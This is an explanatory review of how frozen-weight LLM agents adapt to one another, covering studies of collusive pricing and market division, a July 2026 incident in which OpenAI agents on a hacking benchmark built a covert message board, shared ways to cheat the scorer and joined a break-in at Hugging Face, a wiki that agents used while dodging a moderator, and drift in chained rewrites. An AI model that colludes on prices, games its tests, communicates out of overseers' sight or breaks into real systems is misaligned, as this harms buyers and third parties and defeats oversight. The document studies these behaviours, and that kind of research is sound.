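Implantation shows that the text in a frozen-weight agent's private memory can cause a change in its prices. However, one sentence accounts for less than a tenth of the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and fewer than one sentence in 300 mentioned price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) concludes that the agents avoid price cuts partly because they anticipate retaliation, and these figures support treating retaliation as only part of the explanation. Implantation also does not show how a plan got into the memory. The agent may have written it in response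 to its rival's prices, or the idea may already have been in its weights when the game started.

### Adaptation or a taste for high prices

Business writing often warns against price wars. Two copies of a model that learned this advice in training could each set a high price in the first round and keep it there without ever responding to the other. High prices alone therefore can't rule out the shared-training explanation.

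In another 21 runs, Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the sales prompt. Both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the sales prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself. It had the same weights and instructions in both cases, so the difference must have come from what it read about the market, which shows that it responded to its partner. The estimates of r support the same conclusion for both firms, since they combine the two firms' responses in runs where both had the same prompt. However, these estimates are correlations and don't come from experiments that changed a price.

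Another test is to hide the rival's prices, because agents that simply tend to set high prices would still do so. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same demand formula and an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The prompt specified how much weight each agent should put on future profits, and each agent read up to 100 rounds of market history and its own latest pricing plan. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

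Two agents that both saw each other's past prices, and were told to weight the future at δ = 0.95, settled at 1.80. When only one of them could see the other's prices, the average price fell to 1.58. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices held its own at about 1.60. The rival considered a higher price, then noticed that the other agent's price never changed, and settled at 1.55 to take some of its customers.

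Their theoretical model explains why information matters. If a seller notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the condition for keeping the high price becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_{cut} - \pi_{high}}{\pi_{cut} - \pi_{high} + \rho\,(\pi_{high} - \pi_{comp})}$$

With the profits from the earlier example, the required δ is 0.39 if the rival notices every price cut and 0.56 if it notices half of them. If it never notices, no δ below 1 is enough.

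Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues ran a similar test in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), using agents modelled on Fish and colleagues' design. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original design produced prices close to 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved this figure, and so did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Making agents choose from a fixed list of prices, or state a probability for each price instead of picking one, made little difference. Each condition had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

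The agents' notes also changed, with 96% to 99% discussing the rival when agents had full histories and could see rival prices, but only 3% to 6% when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. Neither experiment completely isolated the agents from each other, because each could still see its own sales, which depend on the other seller's price. Even so, much of the price increase disappeared when agents could no longer see their rivals' prices.

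In one run, Bichler and colleagues set an agent against a programmed seller that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after selling nothing. All buyers went to the cheaper seller, or were split between the two if the prices were equal. From the third round on, the agent set the same price as the programmed seller, which therefore made a sale every round and kept raising its price. By round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed, where they stayed. Neither the programmed seller's rule nor the model's weights had changed. Prices can rise this way without any threat of punishment, and copying a rival's price may also explain some of the high prices between two language models.

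When the other seller was instead a program that kept its price slightly below the agent's, the agent kept its price high for about 200 rounds while the program took most of the profit. The agent then lowered its price, and the program's price fell too. An agent with a fixed tendency to set high prices would have continued to lose profit to the program.

However, the agents also bring inclinations to the market that sometimes reduce their profits. Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two agents told to value the future settled at an average price of 2.31. By the demand formula, each earns about 24 at that price, hardly more than at the competitive price and much less than the 33.75 at the monopoly price. Either agent could have earned more by cutting its price alone, and both could have earned more by cutting their prices together. When the prompt told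 GPT-5-mini agents to care only about immediate profit, they lowered their prices to 1.05, barely above cost, and earned almost nothing. These agents seem to have exaggerated the instruction instead of finding the price that served it. The high prices harmed buyers as collusion would, but they are weak evidence of skilful coordination.

DeepSeek's model behaved more as theory predicts. Two agents told to ignore the future settled at 1.47, so its weights don't always produce high prices. Its instructions, its plans and its rival's prices all affected the price it settled on.

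### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude by staying out of one another's markets. Researchers study this with Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total output sets the price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found that competing firms run by GPT-4 produced so little that prices averaged 12% to 32% above the equilibrium. The same firms made the most profitable investment choice 99.8% of the time, so an inability to optimise probably doesn't explain the high prices.

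Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two firms the option of making two products, A and B, for 50 rounds. The agents didn't know how long the game would last. They saw the results of the last 15 rounds, including their own market shares, and kept files of plans and insights. With a total output of Q units, the price of a product was

$$p = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

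In the main version, one firm's unit cost was 40 for product A and 50 for product B, while the other firm's costs were reversed. In the competitive equilibrium, both firms make both products. For each product, the firm with the lower cost sells 46.7 units and the other sells 26.7, at a price of 63.3. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist, it sells 60 units at a price of 70, and its profit rises from about 1,440 to 1,800 per round.

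Lin and colleagues measured market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 if they share the market equally and 1 if one firm has it all. The researchers measured harm to buyers through consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. In one run with GPT-4.1, the index reached 1 for both products, and consumer surplus was about 73% of its competitive level. Complete division at monopoly prices would have reduced the surplus to 67% of that level.

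The study tested six models, including o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each paired with a copy of itself. Many of them divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Dividing the markets can be efficient when each firm makes what it produces most cheaply, and it is collusive only when the firms also restrict output.

The market division is also easier to explain without co-adaptation than the high prices are. The prompt told agents that making little or none of a product could be justified, particularly when its cost was high. An agent could follow this advice and drop the product that cost it more to make, without considering its rival. If each agent's higher-cost product were the other's lower-cost one, the two would divide the market perfectly.

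Runs with equal costs are therefore more informative, because the costs don't indicate which firm should take which product. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times at each of three levels of randomness, with both equal and unequal costs, and report that the results differed significantly from the competitive equilibrium. In an equal-cost run, a Claude agent wrote that it should watch whether its competitor was trying to coordinate or divide the market. In a run with unequal costs, a Claude agent noted that its competitor had abandoned A completely, which drove up A's price and gave the agent a monopoly. The agents were evidently reading each other's output decisions, but it isn't clear how much these changed their own.

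Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market they had left, even though returning would have been profitable in the short run. They infer that the agents expected a return to provoke retaliation. Some of the agents' notes support this, including one from a GPT-4.1 agent that planned to watch for retaliation or re-entry. But Lin and colleagues also print notes from a Claude agent that had left a market and saw an opportunity to return profitably. The agents may also have stayed out through inertia. Resetting a run and forcing one firm back into the market it had left would show whether the other retaliates.

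### Different agents and more sellers

Competing companies may use different agents or give them different instructions, so Keppo and colleagues changed one of the two sellers at a time. In the table, "patient" agents had δ = 0.95 and "short-sighted" ones had δ = 0. The models are the 32-billion-parameter version unless the table gives a different size.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Average rounds until prices settled |
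|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Patient, with a 14-billion-parameter model that is also patient | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient, with a Q-learning program that still learns | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Patient, with a frozen Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
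| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |

Differences in goals or information cut the price increase by roughly half or more, but a difference in size between two related models had almost no effect on it. In the run with two sizes that Keppo and colleagues examined, the larger model held its price fairly steady, while the smaller one experimented more and gradually moved toward the larger model's price. Apparently, if one seller leads and the other follows, they can coordinate more slowly and still reach nearly the same price.

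Q-learning is an older trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each possible price after each pair of prices in the previous round. Keppo and colleagues first trained these programs against each other, then paired one with a language-model agent. The agent tried to keep its price stable, but the program jumped between prices, and the agent lowered its own price to avoid being undercut. The frozen version of the program no longer updated its table, but its price still varied with the previous round's prices. Because prices in these pairs never settled, the results table gives the lower of the two prices in the last round, which makes the pairs look somewhat more competitive than an average would.

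More sellers should make collusion harder, because each has more to gain by undercutting all the others. Keppo and colleagues tested this with groups of up to five patient agents. They compared every group's prices with 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers, but the demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more. The table compares each group with both 1.47 and the competitive price for its size.

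| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Adding a third seller raised the price to 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three products under this formula, though the agents may also have been drawn to a round number. Adding a fourth and fifth lowered it considerably. Groups of four took 542 rounds on average to settle, and groups of five never settled within 1,000 rounds. Buyers gained from the extra sellers, but measured against the right benchmark, prices stayed above the competitive level. Four sellers charged about as much above that level as two did, and with five, the lowest price in the last round was still some 15% above it. Keppo and colleagues nevertheless conclude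 that collusion fails with five sellers.

In the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, sellers have even more reason to undercut each other, and the competitive price is close to cost. Bichler and colleagues found that most conventional learning programs ended up near that price, although some needed millions of rounds. Two agents like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices so high over five runs of 300 rounds that buyers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. Buyers got 95% with agents that saw summaries of their own results instead of their rivals' prices and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds.

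When the two types were combined, the market price differed with whether the second agent could see its rival's past prices. In one run, an agent of the first type faced an agent that chose price probabilities from a summary in every round, with past prices visible to both. The first agent soon stayed at the ceiling of 0.36. The second matched that price in two-thirds of the rounds and undercut it by one step in the rest, taking all the customers when it did. The market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds, and the second agent earned 66% of the profit. When the researchers hid the rival's prices from the second agent, prices rose and fell in cycles and averaged 0.26. The second agent could still infer from its own sales that high prices were possible.

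With three sellers, mixing the types did lower prices. Markets with both types ended between 0.112 and 0.118, at or very near the competitive level. Three agents of the first type averaged 0.26 at the end. They kept returning to a high price, and each time one of them undercut it. Four agents of the first type failed in their early attempts to raise the price, but from round 74 they all charged the ceiling of 0.36 and shared the profit equally. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once, so the higher price with four sellers may be due to chance.

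## Adaptation through shared memory, files and message boards

Pricing agents respond to rivals that are running at the same time, but agents that never run together can also influence each other through the files they leave. One agent writes a file and finishes its task. Later, another agent finds the file, acts differently because of it and leaves its own file for a third to find. This can happen even if the software deletes each agent's context at the end of its run, because the files remain.

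Write M for the contents of the shared memory. An agent's action then depends on M, and may also change it:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta\bigl(\cdot \mid h,\, R(M)\bigr), \qquad M_{\text{new}} = M + w(a)$$

Here h is the agent's own history, R(M) is the part of the shared memory it reads, and w(a) is the text its action adds. If the agents are stateless and all receive the same task, each starts with the same h and the same weights. Apart from chance, a later agent can then behave differently from an earlier one only because R(M) has changed.

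The list of opinions in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment was a shared memory, but each new entry replaced an old one. A folder or message board can keep every entry, so a new agent can start with what hundreds of earlier agents found out.

Developers often build such channels on purpose, as with ConMem's remembered advice. In a technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few helpers, divide a task among them and exchange information with them. The incident happened because agents without this tool used an ordinary software service as a shared memory.

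### What a group gains from a shared memory

Suppose a task requires two discoveries, one after the other, and an agent has a 1% chance of making each of them during its run. An agent on its own succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 11%. Now let half of them look for the first discovery and write it down, while the other half read it and look for the second. The group succeeds with probability

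$$\bigl(1 - 0.99^{600}\bigr)^2 \approx 0.995$$

and every later agent that reads the result starts with both discoveries. No agent has become any better at making discoveries, and no weights have changed. Mistakes spread in the same way, since an agent has to write down a false claim only once for all the others to read it.

If each agent runs only once, it isn't obvious that this counts as co-adaptation, because the first agent has stopped running and can't adapt to the second. However, the strict definition of coevolution concerns populations. No single milkweed changes its inherited toxins in response to an insect, although its descendants may have different ones. There is a similar reason to treat thousands of copies of a model as a population, in which later agents respond to what earlier agents did in response to others. When runs overlap, the agent that wrote a message may also still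 be running and able to read the reply.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must exploit that weakness to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But they all installed software packages through the same copy of a program called Artifactory.

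*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many of their figures are estimates, because they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable and because their data lacked a small part of the activity.

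Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended, because the weakness couldn't be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for a way to cheat, and noticed in Artifactory's stored files that other agents were fetching packages too. On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a request for help. It and the agents that found the request wrote their messages as directory names. Wijk and colleagues say the agents could create these directories with only the permissions needed to install packages.

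Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but messages sharing information and ideas later dominated, and most of these were about ways to cheat. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. Activity fell after many runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators don't know. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending an average of almost 60 messages and files each.

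The 1,200 agents on the board were a small, atypical minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Most of the board's members were therefore persistent agents with a task they couldn't do, so behavior shared by nearly all of them may not be typical of the other agents.

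Agents had set up another board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 founded this one, but they used it far less. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account by one of the investigators, mentions several active communication platforms in this incident. Several agents evidently thought of setting up a board independently, and most of them then gathered on the same one. The choice of board resembles the choice of a name in the naming game, since a board is useful to an agent only if others read it.

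### A successor and its assignments

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 founded the board, a new agent with the same task discovered it. Wijk and colleagues call the new agent PHASEONE[big], because part of its name is redacted, and say that it was the founder's designated successor. The founder gave it a dossier of unfinished research, so it could start from where the founder had got to, although the two had separate contexts and were supposed to be isolated.

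PHASEONE[big] soon became one of the board's main organisers. It reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," and began assigning different parts of the research to particular agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. The recipients often passed work on to others. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. But most assignments came from other agents, so the group did not depend on a single leader to divide the work.

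The complaint about duplicate efforts shows an organiser changing its behaviour in response to what the other agents were doing, and they then changed theirs in response to its assignments. As far as one can tell from the agents' written reasoning, this is the loop that the definition of co-adaptation requires.

The group also did things that an isolated agent would have had little reason to do. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts in order to find out how the test worked. In many cases PHASEONE[big] appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little of their budget left and urged them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, but their findings stayed on the board. Other agents set up programs to send information to the board after the agents themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running.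 Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's results alone.

### Rules on the board

Hundreds of agents used the same infrastructure and often got in one another's way. They began to use words such as HOLD, STOP, VETO and "owner" to settle who could do what. An agent called JAN183411 asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy some data, and OpenAI quotes the reasoning of an agent that decided to respect the request and wait for permission. Another agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset and asked the team to consent or veto. A teammate rejected the idea because it would mean deceiving a real person from inside the sandbox.

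The rules often failed. In one message, an agent complained that another was blocking a queue with its jobs and had ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues also found that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

The agents' use of HOLD and VETO is poor evidence that they invented a convention. Both words meant roughly what they mean in ordinary English, which all the agents had learned in training. A new agent could have understood the first HOLD it read without having seen earlier ones. But the agents couldn't have learned in training that JAN183411 was copying data at that moment, or who currently owned a piece of the work. They had to learn this from the board, and it changed from hour to hour.

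The format of the messages may be a better example of a convention. OpenAI reports that the agents developed a more structured protocol, with message categories, direct messages and a way to share tools and files. Many messages contained a "zz" marker and instructions for where to leave an answer. A different marker would have worked as well if all the agents had used it.

### Joining the attack

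By July 10, most of the board's messages were about ways to fool the program that scored the test. Some agents thought they could learn more about it from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That day an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in.

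In total, about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board at its height, over 90% quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that joining was unethical and outside their tasks. They joined anyway because they believed the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

The timing suggests that the agents' behavior depended on what was on the board. Agents that found it on July 8 had no attack to join and worked on other ways to cheat. Agents that found it on July 11 joined the attack very quickly. All of them were working on ExploitGym, and many were copies of the same model. However, this isn't a controlled comparison. OpenAI launched the agents in several batches and used more than one model, so the later arrivals may have differed in other ways too.

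OpenAI describes a case in which one message seems to have changed an agent's decision. The agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it.

Like the pricing agents' plans, the reasoning a model writes down may not cause what it does. A version of Fish and colleagues' implantation test could measure the effect of the GO message by restarting the agent from the moment it paused, many times with the message and many times without it.

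The board's messages seem to have made agents much more likely to join the break-in at Hugging Face, but not every agent that read them joined. Some saw what the other agents were doing, called it unethical and left. Others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

### A mistake that everyone inherited

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check whether an agent had found its flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. OpenAI notes that the days of further work, including the attack, did not improve the agents' scores.

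Agents passed on the mistake along with their discoveries. PHASEONE10841 included it in the dossier for its successor, which then organised hundreds of agents to work on deceiving a check that didn't exist. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, because they thought seeing it would disqualify them. Newcomers who followed the warning couldn't finish, because looking at the flag was the only way to do so.

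The group couldn't easily correct the error, because an agent could only find out whether the flag was enough by submitting it, which ended its run. Some agents therefore arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped. Unlike a wrong lesson in a private memory, one on a shared board can mislead every agent that reads it, and their agreement may make it look better supported than it is. Here, hundreds of agents apparently relied on a single reading of one paper.

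### What training had already done

The July board can't show that agents with frozen weights will start communicating on their own, because training had already prepared the main model to do so. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message to a training run on May 12. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes, and over time the notes grew into a message board.

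This earlier board was in use while OpenAI trained the model behind the later July incident. OpenAI also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its investigators found rare cases where agents had learned to use improvised channels when the official collaboration tool was switched off, and they say that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

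During training, the fast loop and the slow loop seem to have operated together. Agents read one another's notes and acted on them. When this helped an agent earn a reward, training made similar behaviour more likely, so the updated model was more inclined to leave notes and look for them. The July agents would have started with this tendency in their weights, even if those weights never changed again.

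The weights were probably fixed during the July runs. OpenAI describes those runs as evaluations, and an evaluation normally tests a fixed version of a model, since otherwise it would be unclear which version the score belonged to. But OpenAI doesn't state that the weights were fixed, either in its summary of the incident or in the parts of its technical report that describe the test environment and the intrusion. The company stopped all training and inference for the model only on July 25, so different batches of agents could have run on different versions of it.

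OpenAI also carried out something close to a reset, though not as an experiment. Heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. The company took it offline on July 5, fixed several weaknesses and rebuilt it, which incidentally cleared the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By the evening of July 8 the agents had a new board, which used directory names instead of files.

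The agents that built the new board could no longer read the old one, so they didn't get the idea from its text. They may have got it from their weights, as OpenAI believes. It says reinforcement in training probably made it easier for the agents to think of using Artifactory this way. But their situation may also have prompted the idea again, since they were stuck, shared a service, and could see traces of others using it. The agent that left the first note in May had no earlier board to learn from either, although OpenAI believes even this behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the official collaboration tool.

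To separate these explanations, OpenAI could run a version of the model from before May on the same tasks, with the same access to Artifactory, and count how often a board appeared. If boards appeared as often as in July, the weeks of training alongside the first board would explain little. Running a third version with no multi-agent training would test OpenAI's explanation for the first note.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products.

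Training is a much weaker explanation for the specific things that agents learned from the board. The board connected two models with different weights, the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a credential from the board and used it to read protected data. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 19 agents running on another internal model found a secret key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents can't guess a secret key from general knowledge, so they must have got it by reading what the earlier agents had left.

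This is the clearest evidence in the case that newcomers can inherit discoveries through text alone. It shows adaptation in only one direction, because the agents that left the key did not respond to those that found it. The evidence of mutual adaptation comes from the board, where agents exchanged assignments, holds and vetoes while they were still running. There, the weights seem to have made the agents ready to look for other agents and help them, while the messages determined how they helped.

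### The DSE Wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that agents had earlier used a public website in much the same way. They had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents and found thousands of messages on the DSE Wiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone could edit.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises a timeline of the agents' activity. The agents had to look up information on the web within a time limit. They were meant only to read websites, but some old wiki software accepts edits through the kind of request that browsers normally use to fetch a page. Agents made some test edits on one wiki on May 11, then started posting to another, the DSE Wiki, on May 24. They left one another answers so that later agents could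 finish in time.

A human moderator noticed the messages and removed them on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16. On June 19 they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, which would be deleted last. One agent posted a warning about the deletions and told others where to find the backup copy. Activity stopped on June 22, except for a brief return on July 1 and 2.

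The warning is a small but clear example of adaptation through shared text. An agent that had never seen a deletion could read the warning and go straight to the backup. The agents had also adapted to the moderator, who made the deletions in response to their edits.

Reports give different figures for the total amount of activity. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, citing Reuters, gives more than 15,000 edits. The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may differ from the number of names.

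At first, the evidence linking the activity to OpenAI was indirect. Outlook Business reports that about half the usernames seemed to refer to the company, that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited the wiki afterwards. OpenAI initially said that it couldn't comment meaningfully on a report it had not been allowed to see, and that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach.

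On September 5, a day after the report came out, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" and that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when (Fortune, 2026).

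The researchers have since added ten more websites to their report. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), no one had traced most of the newly found sites to a company by September 10, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The messages on the other sites are public, but no one has confirmed whose agents wrote them.

It is also uncertain whether the wiki agents' weights were fixed. Willison describes the agents as models in training, while Ars Technica says the activity was probably part of internal testing. If OpenAI was training the model during those weeks, later agents could have learned about the wiki through weight updates as well as by reading it.

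Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, which would explain how so many agents found the same obscure site, and he would like OpenAI to confirm or deny this. But the agents may also have chosen the site independently because it was an obvious choice to them, like two people who both name the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place. The investigators found the wiki partly by asking Kimi K3, another company's model, which kinds of website might accept changes in this way. It listed old wikis, and the second wiki program it named was UseModWiki, the software behind the agents' first test edits. Knowing which software to look for would have greatly narrowed the search, but it doesn't explain why the agents settled on one German site among all those that run such software.

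It is similarly unclear where the "zz" on the July message board came from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that it came from the wiki. If he is right, a habit that began in June as a defence against one moderator survived in July on a different board, where there is no sign that anyone was deleting messages in alphabetical order. The habit would have had to spread through training or through text that both groups of agents could read. But agents could also have chosen "zz" afresh, because it makes a message easy to find at the end of an alphabetical list. Dated records from the training runs could help decide between these explanations. If the marker was already common in Artifactory before June 19, the July agents didn't get it from the wiki's backup pages.

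## Drift when agents read each other's text over many rounds

Agents that repeatedly build on one another's text can end up far from where they began, even if each agent makes only small changes. Drift is cumulative change of this kind, in text or behaviour, that nobody instructed. It requires no goal or learning. A model with frozen weights is a fixed function with some randomness, and drift can occur whenever its output becomes its next input.

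### How small changes accumulate

Suppose a model rewrites a text, another copy rewrites the result, and so on. Each rewrite moves the text's length part of the way towards some value L. If x<sub>n</sub> is the length after n rewrites, and a fraction r of the remaining distance survives each rewrite, then

$$x_{n+1} = L + r\,(x_n - L), \qquad x_n = L + r^n (x_0 - L)$$

Let L be 1,000 characters and r be 0.9. A text of 3,000 characters shrinks to 2,800 in the first rewrite, which looks like ordinary tightening. After ten rewrites it has about 1,700 characters, and after 50 about 1,010. A text that starts with 200 characters grows to 280 in one rewrite and to about 996 in 50. By then the two texts are almost the same length, so a reader can no longer tell from their current lengths how long they were at the start.

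L is an attractor, meaning the process approaches it from many different starting points. The model's weights and instructions determine L, but a test of a single rewrite shows only a slight change in length.

Each copy in this chain reads one text, writes one text and stops. The first copy never sees what the fifth one wrote, and no copy adapts to another. Drift can therefore occur without co-adaptation.

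### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains with real models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. The first agent in each chain received a text written by a person, and each later agent received the previous agent's output, for 50 steps. All agents in a chain had the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. The experiment had 1,800 chains, covering three instructions, 20 starting texts and six models, with five runs of each combination.

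Software measured four properties of the text at every step. A classifier scored toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1, and another program scored positivity from −1 to 1. Difficulty was the estimated years of schooling a reader would need, based on sentence length and the share of hard words. Length was the number of characters.

Toxicity fell very quickly to almost zero. Positivity changed little when agents rephrased texts, but more when they had a freer task. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B tended to lengthen them. In most cases, the distribution of a property after many steps differed significantly from its distribution after one. A developer who chose between two of these models based on a single output could therefore choose badly. For example, when the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's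 texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama 3 8B's were much less toxic after nine.

To locate the attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicted a property at the end of a chain from its value in the starting text:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0, \qquad L = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1 - s$$

The slope s describes the whole chain rather than a single rewrite. For example, an intercept I of 600 characters and a slope of 0.4 would put the attractor at 1,000 characters, with a strength of 0.6. By this definition, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attractors were strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and they were stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties.

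Strength, however, measures how thoroughly a chain erases its starting value, not how closely the final texts agree. If every chain ended at a random length between 100 and 5,000 characters, the slope would be about zero and the strength about one, even though the final lengths would vary widely. This hardly matters for toxicity, because the final scores did gather near zero. It matters more for the two Llama models, whose positivity scores split into two clusters, because a single line can then put the attractor between the clusters, where few texts end up.

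Perez and colleagues compared Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B with their base versions, which had no instruction tuning. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty. It also moved the attractor for length down and the one for difficulty up. All these models are now old, so the attractors' positions are of historical interest, but the method would work on current models.

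Repeated use can also add structure to a text. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), two language models communicated in an artificial language that began as random words, and they slowly made it more regular. The experiment then added generations of learners, each of which learned only part of the language. In one vocabulary from the study, every word for two objects ends in "pepi" and every word for three ends in "pitite". Earlier work on human language suggested that a weak preference in each learner can have strong effects when a language passes through many learners.

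### Conversations between two copies of Claude

Two agents in a conversation keep answering each other, and everything they have written stays in both contexts, whereas text in a chain moves in only one direction. In a test reported in the Claude Opus 4 system card (2025), Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as a statement that they had complete freedom.

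In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to spiritual or poetic themes such as cosmic unity. Some ended in symbols and empty space. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

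Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the outcome to a slight bias that recursion amplifies. Claude may lean towards spiritual subjects too slightly to notice in an ordinary answer, and each copy then builds on text that already leans that way. This explanation fits the telephone game well, but nobody has shown that it is correct for Claude.

Two of Anthropic's observations show that the setting matters as well as the bias. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual content appeared. When the model had a specific task or role in an automated safety test, it reached the bliss state within 50 turns in only about 13% of interactions. That is still surprisingly often, since some of those tasks were harmful and unrelated to spirituality.

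The conversations are mutual in that each copy responds to what the other has just written. But the copies have the same weights and see nearly the same transcript, so the exchange differs little from one model extending a single text. To test this, an experimenter could have one copy write both sides. If it arrived at the same themes, a model repeatedly reading and extending its own text would be enough to explain them, without a second agent.

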